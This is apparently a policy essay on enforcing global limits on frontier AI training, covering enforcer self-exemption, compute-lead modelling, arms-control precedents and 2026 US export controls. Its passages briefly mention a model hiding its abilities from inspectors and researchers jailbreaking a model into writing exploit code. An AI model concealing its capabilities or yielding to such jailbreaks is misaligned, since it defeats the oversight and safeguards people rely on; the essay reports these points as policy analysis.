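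The United States and China should find it easier to agree on the order of steps, because both have frontier programmes to stop and could stop on the same day. A dominant enforcer facing much weaker states would be closer to the American position in 1946. It would have the most to give up, and nobody could make it keep to a timetable.

### The claim that the enforcer needs frontier AI

Nuclear inspectors use cameras, seals and radiation detectors, and having nuclear weapons would not help them detect violations. But AI that exceeds the limits might help an enforcer find violators, test their models and defend itself against them. How much of an exemption this would justify depends on the task.

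AI can speed up the search for hidden projects, but the results depend mostly on data such as satellite images and electricity records. A cap on new training would also leave existing models available for this work. Better models might find subtler patterns, but the enforcer would have to show that existing models had failed before using this as a reason to train new ones.

Inspectors also need little extra capability to test a suspect model. If they have access to it, they can directly measure how well it writes attack software or plans a task. But they might need a stronger model if the suspect one could hide its abilities, and they could not easily rule that out.

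Defence is the most convincing reason for the enforcer to exempt itself, because old models and better data might not stop a violator's stronger model from breaking into the enforcer's networks. The enforcer would need capability close to the violator's, either ready in advance or quickly available.

The size of the exemption the enforcer would need depends on how well it can detect violations. If 16 H100 chips take about two years to reach the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 of them could reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, some thirty times the cap, and spies might miss a cluster of that size. An enforcer that wanted to match a hidden rival's strongest possible model could therefore claim a right to train at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If its spies learned to find clusters of 100 chips reliably, the same reasoning would justify only about 3 × 10^24. An exemption based on need should shrink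 as detection improves. If it stays the same or grows, the enforcer probably has another motive.

Outsiders could not easily apply this test, because the size of the exemption depends on what the enforcer's spies have failed to find, and the enforcer would keep its estimate secret. It could always say that a larger hidden project was possible. Its own research might also increase the need for a larger exemption. If it discovered a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute and the method leaked, a hidden cluster of 100 chips would become as dangerous as one of 1,000 had been.

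Research on defences against germ weapons raises a similar problem. The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work, and some of it involves making what the treaty was meant to abolish. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said all of this was defensive, and it may well have been, but a foreign government that found the same equipment could not easily have told whether it was meant for defence or attack.

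A defensive exemption for AI would be harder to contain than one for germs made to test vaccines. A model trained to protect the enforcer's networks could also improve the economy and write better software, so the government and companies that owned it would have strong reasons to use it for more than defence.

### How dominant states use and escape law

In *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005), the legal scholar Nico Krisch examined periods of Spanish, British and American dominance. He found that dominant states use international law where it suits them, withdraw from it where it constrains them, try to make it more hierarchical, and replace parts of it with their own domestic law.

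*Imperial International Law* (2004), the working paper behind the article, explains why a strong state uses international law. One treaty takes less effort than separate negotiations with every country. Weaker states follow rules more willingly if they had some influence over them, and rules that other states accept can outlast the strong state's decline. The drawback is that international rules formally apply to everyone who makes them, so a state has few ways to make international law that binds only others. Domestic law has no such restriction, so a government can regulate foreigners through its own statutes and courts without giving them a vote.

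Krisch thinks a dominant state sometimes chooses law over freedom. A state that expects to decline has more reason to tie itself to lasting institutions, as the United States did after the Second World War. The United States also supported binding trade rules in the World Trade Organization because it wanted to regulate others more than it wanted to be unconstrained. From 2017 it went back on that choice by blocking the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

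This suggests that a state in the position Aschenbrenner describes would have little reason to bind itself, because it would expect its AI lead to grow. Krisch offers his examples as illustrations rather than a test, since there have been few dominant states and they differed greatly. He also thinks some norms become so strong that leaders never consider breaking them. For example, no great power today would propose direct colonial rule. States have not yet formed a comparable norm against keeping frontier AI for themselves.

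*Trump 2 0 A Disruptive Peripeteia For International Law* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, suggests that the Trump administration's withdrawals can be read as accelerating the strategy Krisch described. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that the United States has recently gone further, withdrawing more thoroughly and reinterpreting the rules in more extreme ways.

### The chip rule of November 2026

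The American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to chips are a current example of domestic law with worldwide reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, released them on 16 November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and they took effect three days later. The restrictions close a gap in earlier controls, under which Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips directly but could rent time on them in other countries.

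Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (the government's measure of chip power), or roughly 2,500 H100s. Data centres already selling more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

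A separate rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that someone will divert them to China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting another senior official. But this licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. A supplier would therefore need a licence to send chips to a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, but would only need to file reports to send them to an American company's data centre next door.

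The exclusion has a plausible basis in enforcement, since American courts can punish an American company wherever it operates. It is also limited, because an American-owned data centre abroad that rented large amounts of compute to a Chinese company would still come under the worldwide requirement. The difference in treatment does favour American firms, but it is weak evidence that the United States intended to favour them.

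The rule doesn't limit AI development, even for Chinese companies. A company could stay below the rental threshold and still train a model forbidden by the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because a cluster of 2,500 H100s could reach the treaty's 10^24 cap in under a week. An export control could not limit training inside the United States, so the lack of an American cap is weak evidence of whether Washington would accept one in a treaty.

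The way the United States made the rule is better evidence of how it might enforce limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the agency will take public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The countries on the list had no vote, and the agency warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

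The same document also cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and restricted exports of some model weights. The restriction on weights would have applied mainly to American developers, but the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that both the industry and American allies had objected to the wider rule, so cancelling it was also a concession to other countries.

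### When the United States gave up its own weapons

Dominant states have sometimes accepted the limits they wanted for others. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The Biological Weapons Convention came later. When a defector exposed the secret Soviet programme in 1989, the United States did not resume its own.

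The United States was slow to give up its chemical weapons. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed keeping 2% of the stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined a ban. Critics said this temporary exemption would create a privileged class of owners. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, and negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention the next year. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes and destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

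The United States kept some exceptions in both cases. Nixon's decision did not cover tear gas or the herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The law's exceptions limit what outsiders can verify, but the government still destroyed the weapons.

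Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military use. They acted slowly, their effects depended on the weather, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons instead. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson added that germ weapons were cheap, so a country with costly nuclear weapons had no interest in showing poorer countries how to match it. Frontier AI has some of these features and lacks others:

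| Condition | Biological weapons in 1969 | Chemical weapons in 1991 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low and unpredictable | Modest against troops with protective clothing | High, in the view of the American government |
| Another weapon that could do the job | Nuclear weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | None, if AI proves decisive |
| Civilian value of what the state gave up | Almost none | Almost none | Very large |
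| Compliance by others | Not required | Required by treaty, with inspections | Hard to verify at present |
| Danger to the owner | An epidemic could spread back | Leaks and accidents | Loss of control |

The first three conditions are strong reasons to doubt that the enforcer would limit itself. The anthrax case involved no objection like Trump's that regulation might destroy "trillions of dollars of value." Under a cap, a government could keep the revenue from existing models but would give up whatever larger ones might earn.

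The main reason to expect a different outcome is that advanced AI could endanger its owner. Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and people who fear losing control of AI describe superintelligence in almost the same words. Meselson's argument also applies, because trained models are easy to copy and a leader's discoveries can spread to its rivals. If American leaders came to see the most advanced AI as a weapon that nobody could control, they might give it up without waiting for China, as Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. If they expected to control it, they would have the same reason to keep it as the five recognised nuclear powers have to keep their bombs.

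Whether other countries comply seems to matter less than these beliefs. The United States gave up germ weapons with no assurance that others would do the same. In 1946 it refused to give up atomic bombs without very strong assurances, because it would have lost more if another country cheated.

### What would settle the question

No state has enforced limits on frontier AI, so for now the evidence has to come from proposals. If the United States drafted a treaty that capped its own training from the same day as everyone else's, covered its defence laboratories and let foreign inspectors into them, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that the enforcer would exempt itself. A draft that excluded national security, or let the United States decide when its own obligations began, would support the prediction.

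Whether the enforcer complied under pressure would be a better test of the second premise than any text. Suppose its spies suspected a hidden project abroad, and its own companies could train a stronger model in response. If the enforcer stayed under the cap until the suspicion was resolved, and foreign inspectors with access to its civilian and military data centres confirmed this, the premise would have failed in the case where it is most likely to hold. If the enforcer began a larger run to protect itself, the premise would have held, unless inspectors confirmed that the run was no larger than the threat required and that the enforcer gave up the model afterwards.

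## Whether enforcement would lock in the enforcer's AI lead

Enforcement widens the enforcer's lead only if the enforcer at least partly exempts itself. How much the lead widens depends on what other states could still do. A cap that applied equally to everyone would shrink the lead.

### Three versions of the same limits

Researchers compare training runs by their effective compute, which is the FLOP a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency it has gained from better methods and data. Suppose developers in two states each increase their training compute fivefold and their efficiency threefold every year, so their effective compute grows 15-fold. If the United States is six months ahead, it has √15, or about 3.9, times as much effective compute as its rival. In general, if a leader starts with *G* times its rival's effective compute, and each year the leader's grows by a factor of *e*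 and the rival's by a factor of *r*, the lead after *t* years is *G* × (*e*/*r*)^*t*. This assumes nobody cheats or steals, and both states have enough chips for any run the limits permit.

If the limits cap both states at the level the United States has already reached, China catches up in six months. A small gap would remain if the cap counted only FLOP, because American developers would still have six months of better methods, which would make them about 1.7 times as efficient until China learned those methods. The United States, with about five times China's compute, could also run more copies of the same model. A low cap makes that advantage more important, because training would use very few of the chips. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the capacity of the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100s. On paper, it could finish a training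 run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, in about eleven minutes and then use its chips to run models for the rest of the year.

If the limits freeze the rival while the United States exempts itself, the American lead multiplies by 15 each year, so two states that started level would be 225-fold apart after two years. This assumes that the rival cannot improve its methods either. If its developers could read American research and keep up with American efficiency, the two-year gap would be 25-fold, from training compute alone.

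The enforcer might also slow down without stopping, for example by keeping its training runs at their present size while continuing to improve its methods. Its effective compute would then triple each year. If it started level with a frozen rival, it would have nine times as much effective compute as the rival after two years, and 225 times as much after almost five. Slowing the enforcer gives other states and its own voters more time to object, but its lead still grows for as long as the rival is frozen.

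The table starts each version with the United States six months ahead and counts the cap in effective compute.

| Whom the limits stop | Enforcer's yearly growth | Rival's yearly growth | Enforcer's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15-fold | 15-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Both, at the same cap | None | 15-fold, until it reaches the cap | None |
| Only the rival | 15-fold | None | About 870-fold |
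| The rival entirely, and the size of the enforcer's runs | 3-fold | None | About 35-fold |

The fivefold rate is fairly well established. Epoch AI, whose dashboard still gave that rate in November 2026, puts the likely range at four to six. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate that now looks low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that gives its author's own views, gives a guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Two states that started level would be 2,500-fold apart after two years of one-sided limits if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and 100-fold apart if it improved twofold.

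Training compute may also grow more slowly in future. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so frontier developers can increase their compute fivefold a year only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once the top companies hold most of the chips, their compute can grow no faster than chip production. If compute grew 2.5-fold and efficiency threefold each year, the two-year gap would be about 56-fold.

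A model with 225 times the effective compute is less than 225 times as useful. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two years of one-sided limits would open a gap of about 28 points, roughly the distance between GPT-4, from March 2023, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. People used both for similar jobs, but the later model could do far more of them without help.

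### How AI speeds up AI research

The example keeps the growth rates fixed, but AI can raise them. As models get better at writing code and running experiments, researchers find better methods sooner. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which speed up the next improvements.

This process speeds up if the returns to research are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. The returns are 1 if doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. With returns of 2, doubling the research makes the AI workforce four times as productive. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes half as long as the last one. With returns of 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as productive, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

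According to the Epoch AI article on efficiency, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, and would be several times higher if they assumed tenfold. But they also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. The article describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP and adding later improvements gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. The largest experiment used only 10^18 FLOP, so most of that figure is extrapolation.

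If new methods pay off mainly in large runs, a cap on training would also weaken the feedback. The article rates a runaway acceleration as less likely than its author did before reviewing the evidence, but still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold within a year of AI taking over the research.

A cap on training runs might not stop the feedback, though, because much of the research happens outside those runs. Final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on compute for research and development, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Experiments take up much of the rest, and each one can be far below the cap. Better data also improves models without larger runs, and probably explains a good part of recent progress. Running ten thousand AI systems as researchers counts as using a model, which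 most caps allow. Scher and colleagues want to ban the research itself for this reason.

Even an equal cap on FLOP could therefore leave states unequal. A state with five times the chips could run five times as many AI researchers. If its total research reached five times its rival's, and efficiency rose in proportion to total research, its models would have five times the effective compute of its rival's for the same number of FLOP. The rival would keep up only if limits also covered research or if it could learn of the other state's discoveries.

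### Whether one country could outgrow the world

A state that led in AI might also pull away economically without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and reaches tentative conclusions. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. AI able to do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could spend its output on building AI systems and robots, which would produce the output to build still more.

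Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In Forethought's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If its output starts at *Y*, its output after *t* years is *Y* / (1 − *kYt*), where *k* is a constant. A small difference in starting size becomes an enormous gap in output as *kYt* for the larger economy approaches 1, where the formula divides by zero. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. For one country to end up with nearly all the world's output, economies would have to double every couple of years.

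Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow as if they were one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded with each other. It would need more than half. In the model, if a bloc started with 60% of world output and grew 6% in its first year, the other 40% would grow 4%, and the bloc would have 93% of the total after 16 years. Forethought thinks a leader in AI might exceed half of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

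No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought expects a leader to cut its trade gradually or bargain for terms that preserve its advantage, since a fast-growing leader would soon make up any loss. The bloc's own members also risk being excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal partners exclude the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. A shared ideology might prevent such a split, and within a single country, the government could forbid one.

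Forethought finds the spread of technology by far the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, a single published graph made the method easier to reproduce. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American AI taught a German factory to build robots, Germany would have the robots and could use them to build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Forethought thinks it might do so if a small group seized power, or if an alliance wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

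Enforcing global limits could give the leader in AI some of the control it would otherwise lack. An enforcer that already tracked chips, inspected data centres and stopped foreign training runs would have removed the easiest ways for other countries to catch up. Forethought says a leader is more likely to pass half of world output if it prevents other countries from developing near-frontier AI. But limits on training would not stop a German company from buying AI services or keeping the robots it built with them. To prevent that, the enforcer would have to stop exporting AI altogether, and it would lose revenue and allies.

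A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the same argument, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks copying would stop anyway. Once AI systems did the research, no human employees would know the secrets, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or hire away. The leader's better AI would also defend its networks against hackers. This is plausible for methods that stay inside a data centre, but not for robots that customers can take apart.

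### How large the lead is now

The American lead in compute is large but hard to measure. If chip sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about three quarters of the computing power in use in November 2026 was added after Segal's May 2025 estimate. But Huawei's small output suggests that the American share has not collapsed. Shares by country also don't show who uses the chips, because Chinese companies rent some chips located abroad.

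Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The best open models, many of them Chinese, have been about 4 months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models on hacking tasks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had found open models six to ten months behind closed ones. It warns that its tests cover only hacking and cannot be used to predict whether open models will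 match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6 and that its overall ability matched that of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Other measurements produce very different results, largely because they use different tests. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but on the tests DeepSeek reported, it was about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests had never been public, so developers could not have trained their models on them. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

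The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison of scores on LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles. China's best model was 3% behind after DeepSeek's September release (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can represent many months of progress. The measurements in months, especially those from unpublished tests, are better evidence of how far behind China is.

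### What chip controls have done to the gap

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Since then, China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind, according to the German broadcaster DW. Chinese companies responded to the restrictions by concentrating on cheaper open models that worked well enough on weaker chips. The controls have not stopped them from following closely. China might have caught up completely without the controls, but there is no way to observe what would have happened.

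The controls probably help explain why Chinese companies train on less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 still scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index, less than six months after GPT-5's release.

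As in the three-case example, an export control slows the rival's growth without freezing it. If controls had cut the growth of Chinese training compute from fivefold to threefold a year and left everything else unchanged, the American lead would have grown about 2.8-fold every two years. The record since 2023 shows no such steady widening. Either the controls slowed Chinese companies less than that, or the companies made up the difference through better methods and copying.

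One way to copy a model is distillation, training a new model on its answers. American companies have accused Chinese ones of this, and several of those accused deny relying on it. In November 2026 American companies were making distillation harder just as their government restricted the renting of chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Z.ai had allegedly delayed new models because it was short of chips, and that the gap might grow to nine months. But the article appeared about a week after the new restrictions took effect, too soon for them to have had much influence on finished models. If the gap does grow, it will be hard to tell how much is due to chips and how much to distillation.

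Chip controls can also weaken over time because they push rivals to find replacements. DeepSeek, for example, is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which the United States cannot withhold. An enforcer that relied on denying chips would therefore have the most influence at the start.

### Whether a lead bought by enforcement would last

Whether enforcement would lock in the enforcer's lead depends on whether it stops rivals from copying as well as limiting their training. Suppose the limits hold a rival's training runs at a fixed size but let it use any method it can learn, while the enforcer's own runs grow fivefold a year. The rival can match the enforcer's latest model once better methods reduce the compute needed to the permitted amount.

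Estimates of how quickly that cost falls differ widely. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* gives the highest. Commenters thought it too high, though one found a fall of 16 to 26 times a year reasonable for matching test scores and thought threefold too low. If the cost falls 16-fold a year, the rival would match the model the enforcer releases after one year about seven months after its release, and the model it releases after two years about 14 months after. If the cost falls threefold a year, those lags would be about a year and a half and nearly three years. So a cap on the size of rivals' runs widens the lag steadily, but by less than the gap in compute suggests.

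These estimates partly reflect distillation, which requires access to the leader's models. An enforcer that sold access to its best systems would help its rivals, while one that kept them secret would give up most of the income from them. That income matters a great deal to American AI companies, so they would probably lobby against secrecy. The same pressure helps explain why technology spreads in Forethought's account.

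A lead could also outlast the enforcement that created it. Suppose one-sided limits end after two years with the enforcer 225-fold ahead. If both states then grow 15-fold a year, the lead never shrinks. If the rival instead reaches 50-fold growth a year by copying, while the enforcer stays at 15-fold, it still needs four and a half years to catch up. A short period of one-sided limits might therefore decide who leads for much longer, even if the enforcer keeps a promise to end them.

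Forethought describes how a temporary lead might become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of most of the energy in space while it was ahead would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. Forethought doesn't know whether a leader could take more than its share, since other countries would see the danger and might resist. This is a much more remote possibility than a lead in models, and it depends on the very fast growth that most economists doubt.

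One-sided limits, which bind other states but not the enforcer, would probably preserve and widen the enforcer's lead for as long as it could maintain them, and for some years afterwards. The lead would become permanent only if AI progress strongly sped up further AI research and the enforcer kept its discoveries to itself, and the evidence for both is weak. Equal limits would narrow the lead in models but leave the lead in chips untouched. Hardware that locks every state's chips together could prevent one-sided limits from the start, if states agreed to it early enough.

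### What to measure

A regular count of AI chips by location and by the nationality of the companies using them would show how large the enforcer's lead in compute is and whether enforcement changed it. Epoch AI began publishing a breakdown of chips by owner in April 2026, but it does not attribute rented chips to the companies that use them.

The November restrictions offer a natural experiment on the lead in models. CAISI could give the same unpublished tests to Chinese models every few months through 2027. A lag of more than 14 months, the longest Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, would suggest that tighter controls can widen the gap. Comparing Chinese companies that relied on rented American chips with those that train on Huawei chips would help separate the effects of chips and distillation, because both groups face the same defences against distillation.

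The strength of the research feedback is harder to measure because companies keep their methods secret. The Epoch AI article suggests repeating the comparison of old and new methods at much larger scales, and tracking progress when researchers run short of compute. If AI systems did most of the research and models trained with a fixed amount of compute still improved as quickly as before, a cap on FLOP alone would not keep states' AI capabilities equal.

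Someone could also measure how many months pass between a company discovering a new method and a foreign company using it. If the gap grew as AI took over research, the commenter who expects secrets to stop leaking would be right, and an exempt enforcer could expect to keep its lead. If the gap stayed at a few months even for methods that companies tried to hide, the enforcer would have to keep adding restrictions to stay ahead.

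## Whether other states would accept the enforcer as legitimate

An enforcer that stayed ahead by adding restrictions would be asking other states to obey rules that kept them behind. Some might obey because they thought the limits were right, and others because they had no choice. States that thought the rules were fair would need much less monitoring.

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, asks why states follow international rules when no world government enforces them. States may fear punishment, calculate that obeying is in their interest, or believe that they ought to obey, a belief Hurd calls legitimacy.

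Suppose a government discovers an undeclared warehouse of AI chips on its territory. If it obeys the limits out of fear, it will report the chips only if it thinks the enforcer would find them anyway. If it obeys out of self-interest, it will report them only if good relations with the enforcer are worth more to it than the chips. If it believes in the limits, it will report them even if nobody else would ever have known. An enforcer can threaten or pay states over violations it already suspects, but it depends heavily on states' belief in the limits to learn about the others.

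### What the enforcer needs from other countries

A dominant power can withhold its own chips without anyone's permission, but it needs other countries to admit its inspectors, and its intelligence services rely on foreign partners for tips. Smuggled chips may pass through several countries, and often only the customs officers and dealers there know about them.

A modest loss of cooperation can greatly weaken enforcement. Suppose the enforcer can trace a chip only if the exporting country, the transit country and the destination all help. If each independently helps 90% of the time, the enforcer traces 73% of the chips, but if each helps only 60% of the time, it traces 22%.

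Harsher penalties could make up for this. The state in the earlier example gains 1 by keeping an agreement and 10 by cheating undetected, and loses 5 if caught. A 73% chance of detection deters it, but at 22% the penalty would have to be more than 30. The enforcer would need threats six times as severe to make up for the missing records, and those threats would probably make other governments even less willing to help. These numbers are invented, but the two wars the United States fought against Iraq suggest that the effect is real.

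The United Nations Security Council approved the 1991 Gulf War but not the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other governments paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost of the 1991 war. In 2003, the United States paid most of the cost, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory. Approval was not the only difference, since Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990 and the Gulf monarchies had their own reasons to pay.

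The 2003 war also damaged trust in American intelligence. The United States had told the Security Council that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, and nobody found them. Ten years later Washington said, correctly, that Syria's government had used nerve gas on civilians. The British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining air strikes, and Prime Minister David Cameron said the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion. An AI enforcer would need even more trust, because a forbidden training run leaves no victims or craters for other countries to examine.

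### A treaty with two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the longest-running test of whether states will obey an openly unequal rule. In Article VI, its parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that they must conclude these negotiations as well as hold them. The five recognised nuclear powers have not concluded them.

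Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons once had some leverage, because the treaty originally ran for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent, and in return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty the next year, but the United States Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. Countries considering a permanent AI treaty could reasonably ask what leverage they would have after joining.

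India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start. It had lost a war to China in 1962, and the treaty recognized China as a nuclear power because it had tested a bomb in 1964, while India would have had to give up nuclear weapons permanently. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the United States persuaded the countries that control nuclear exports to exempt India from their ban on trade with states that do not accept full inspections. This gave India much of what the treaty offers its members, though it had not signed. American officials had reasons for this, including India's value as a counterweight to China, but the exemption showed that the strongest state could get the rules changed for a country it favored.

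In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. It came into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has, and neither have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and in its first 55 years only North Korea announced that it was leaving. A treaty that recognises five nuclear powers and bars other members from joining them can evidently last for decades while many members resent it. Most of them had no plans to build a bomb, and the treaty gives each some assurance that its neighbours won't build one. They can accept the rule against new nuclear powers without accepting that the five have a right to stay nuclear.

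The resentment is clearest over inspections. After the 1991 war, inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden from them, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a voluntary agreement giving them wider access. Most members accepted it. Brazil refused, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Limits on AI would need inspections at least this intrusive, so Brazil's refusal may be a better guide to how states would respond than the small number of withdrawals. AI also has far more civilian value than a bomb, so states would give up more by obeying an unequal rule.

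### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws in software. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, there were about 150 of these organisations in more than fifteen countries, in sectors such as energy, water and health.

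Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that by several accounts the order was the first export control on particular AI models.

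The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its letter gave no details, but the government said orally that it was concerned someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

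Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the weakness was minor and that the same standard would stop every leading company from releasing new models. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit code, including a Chinese open model and a smaller, older Anthropic model. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but more than 120 security specialists also signed a letter against the order, according to Clubic.

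On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. The company also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to give other American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

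### How allied politicians reacted

Many complained about dependence on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, said a nation relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight" (quoted in Rennolds, 2026, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*). The former prime minister Édouard Philippe accused Washington of subjecting AI to "its logic of power". Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were trying out. Several politicians called for more investment in European models.

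Others objected mainly to how the United States had acted. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist" (Associated Press, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared Macron's worry about sudden cutoffs.

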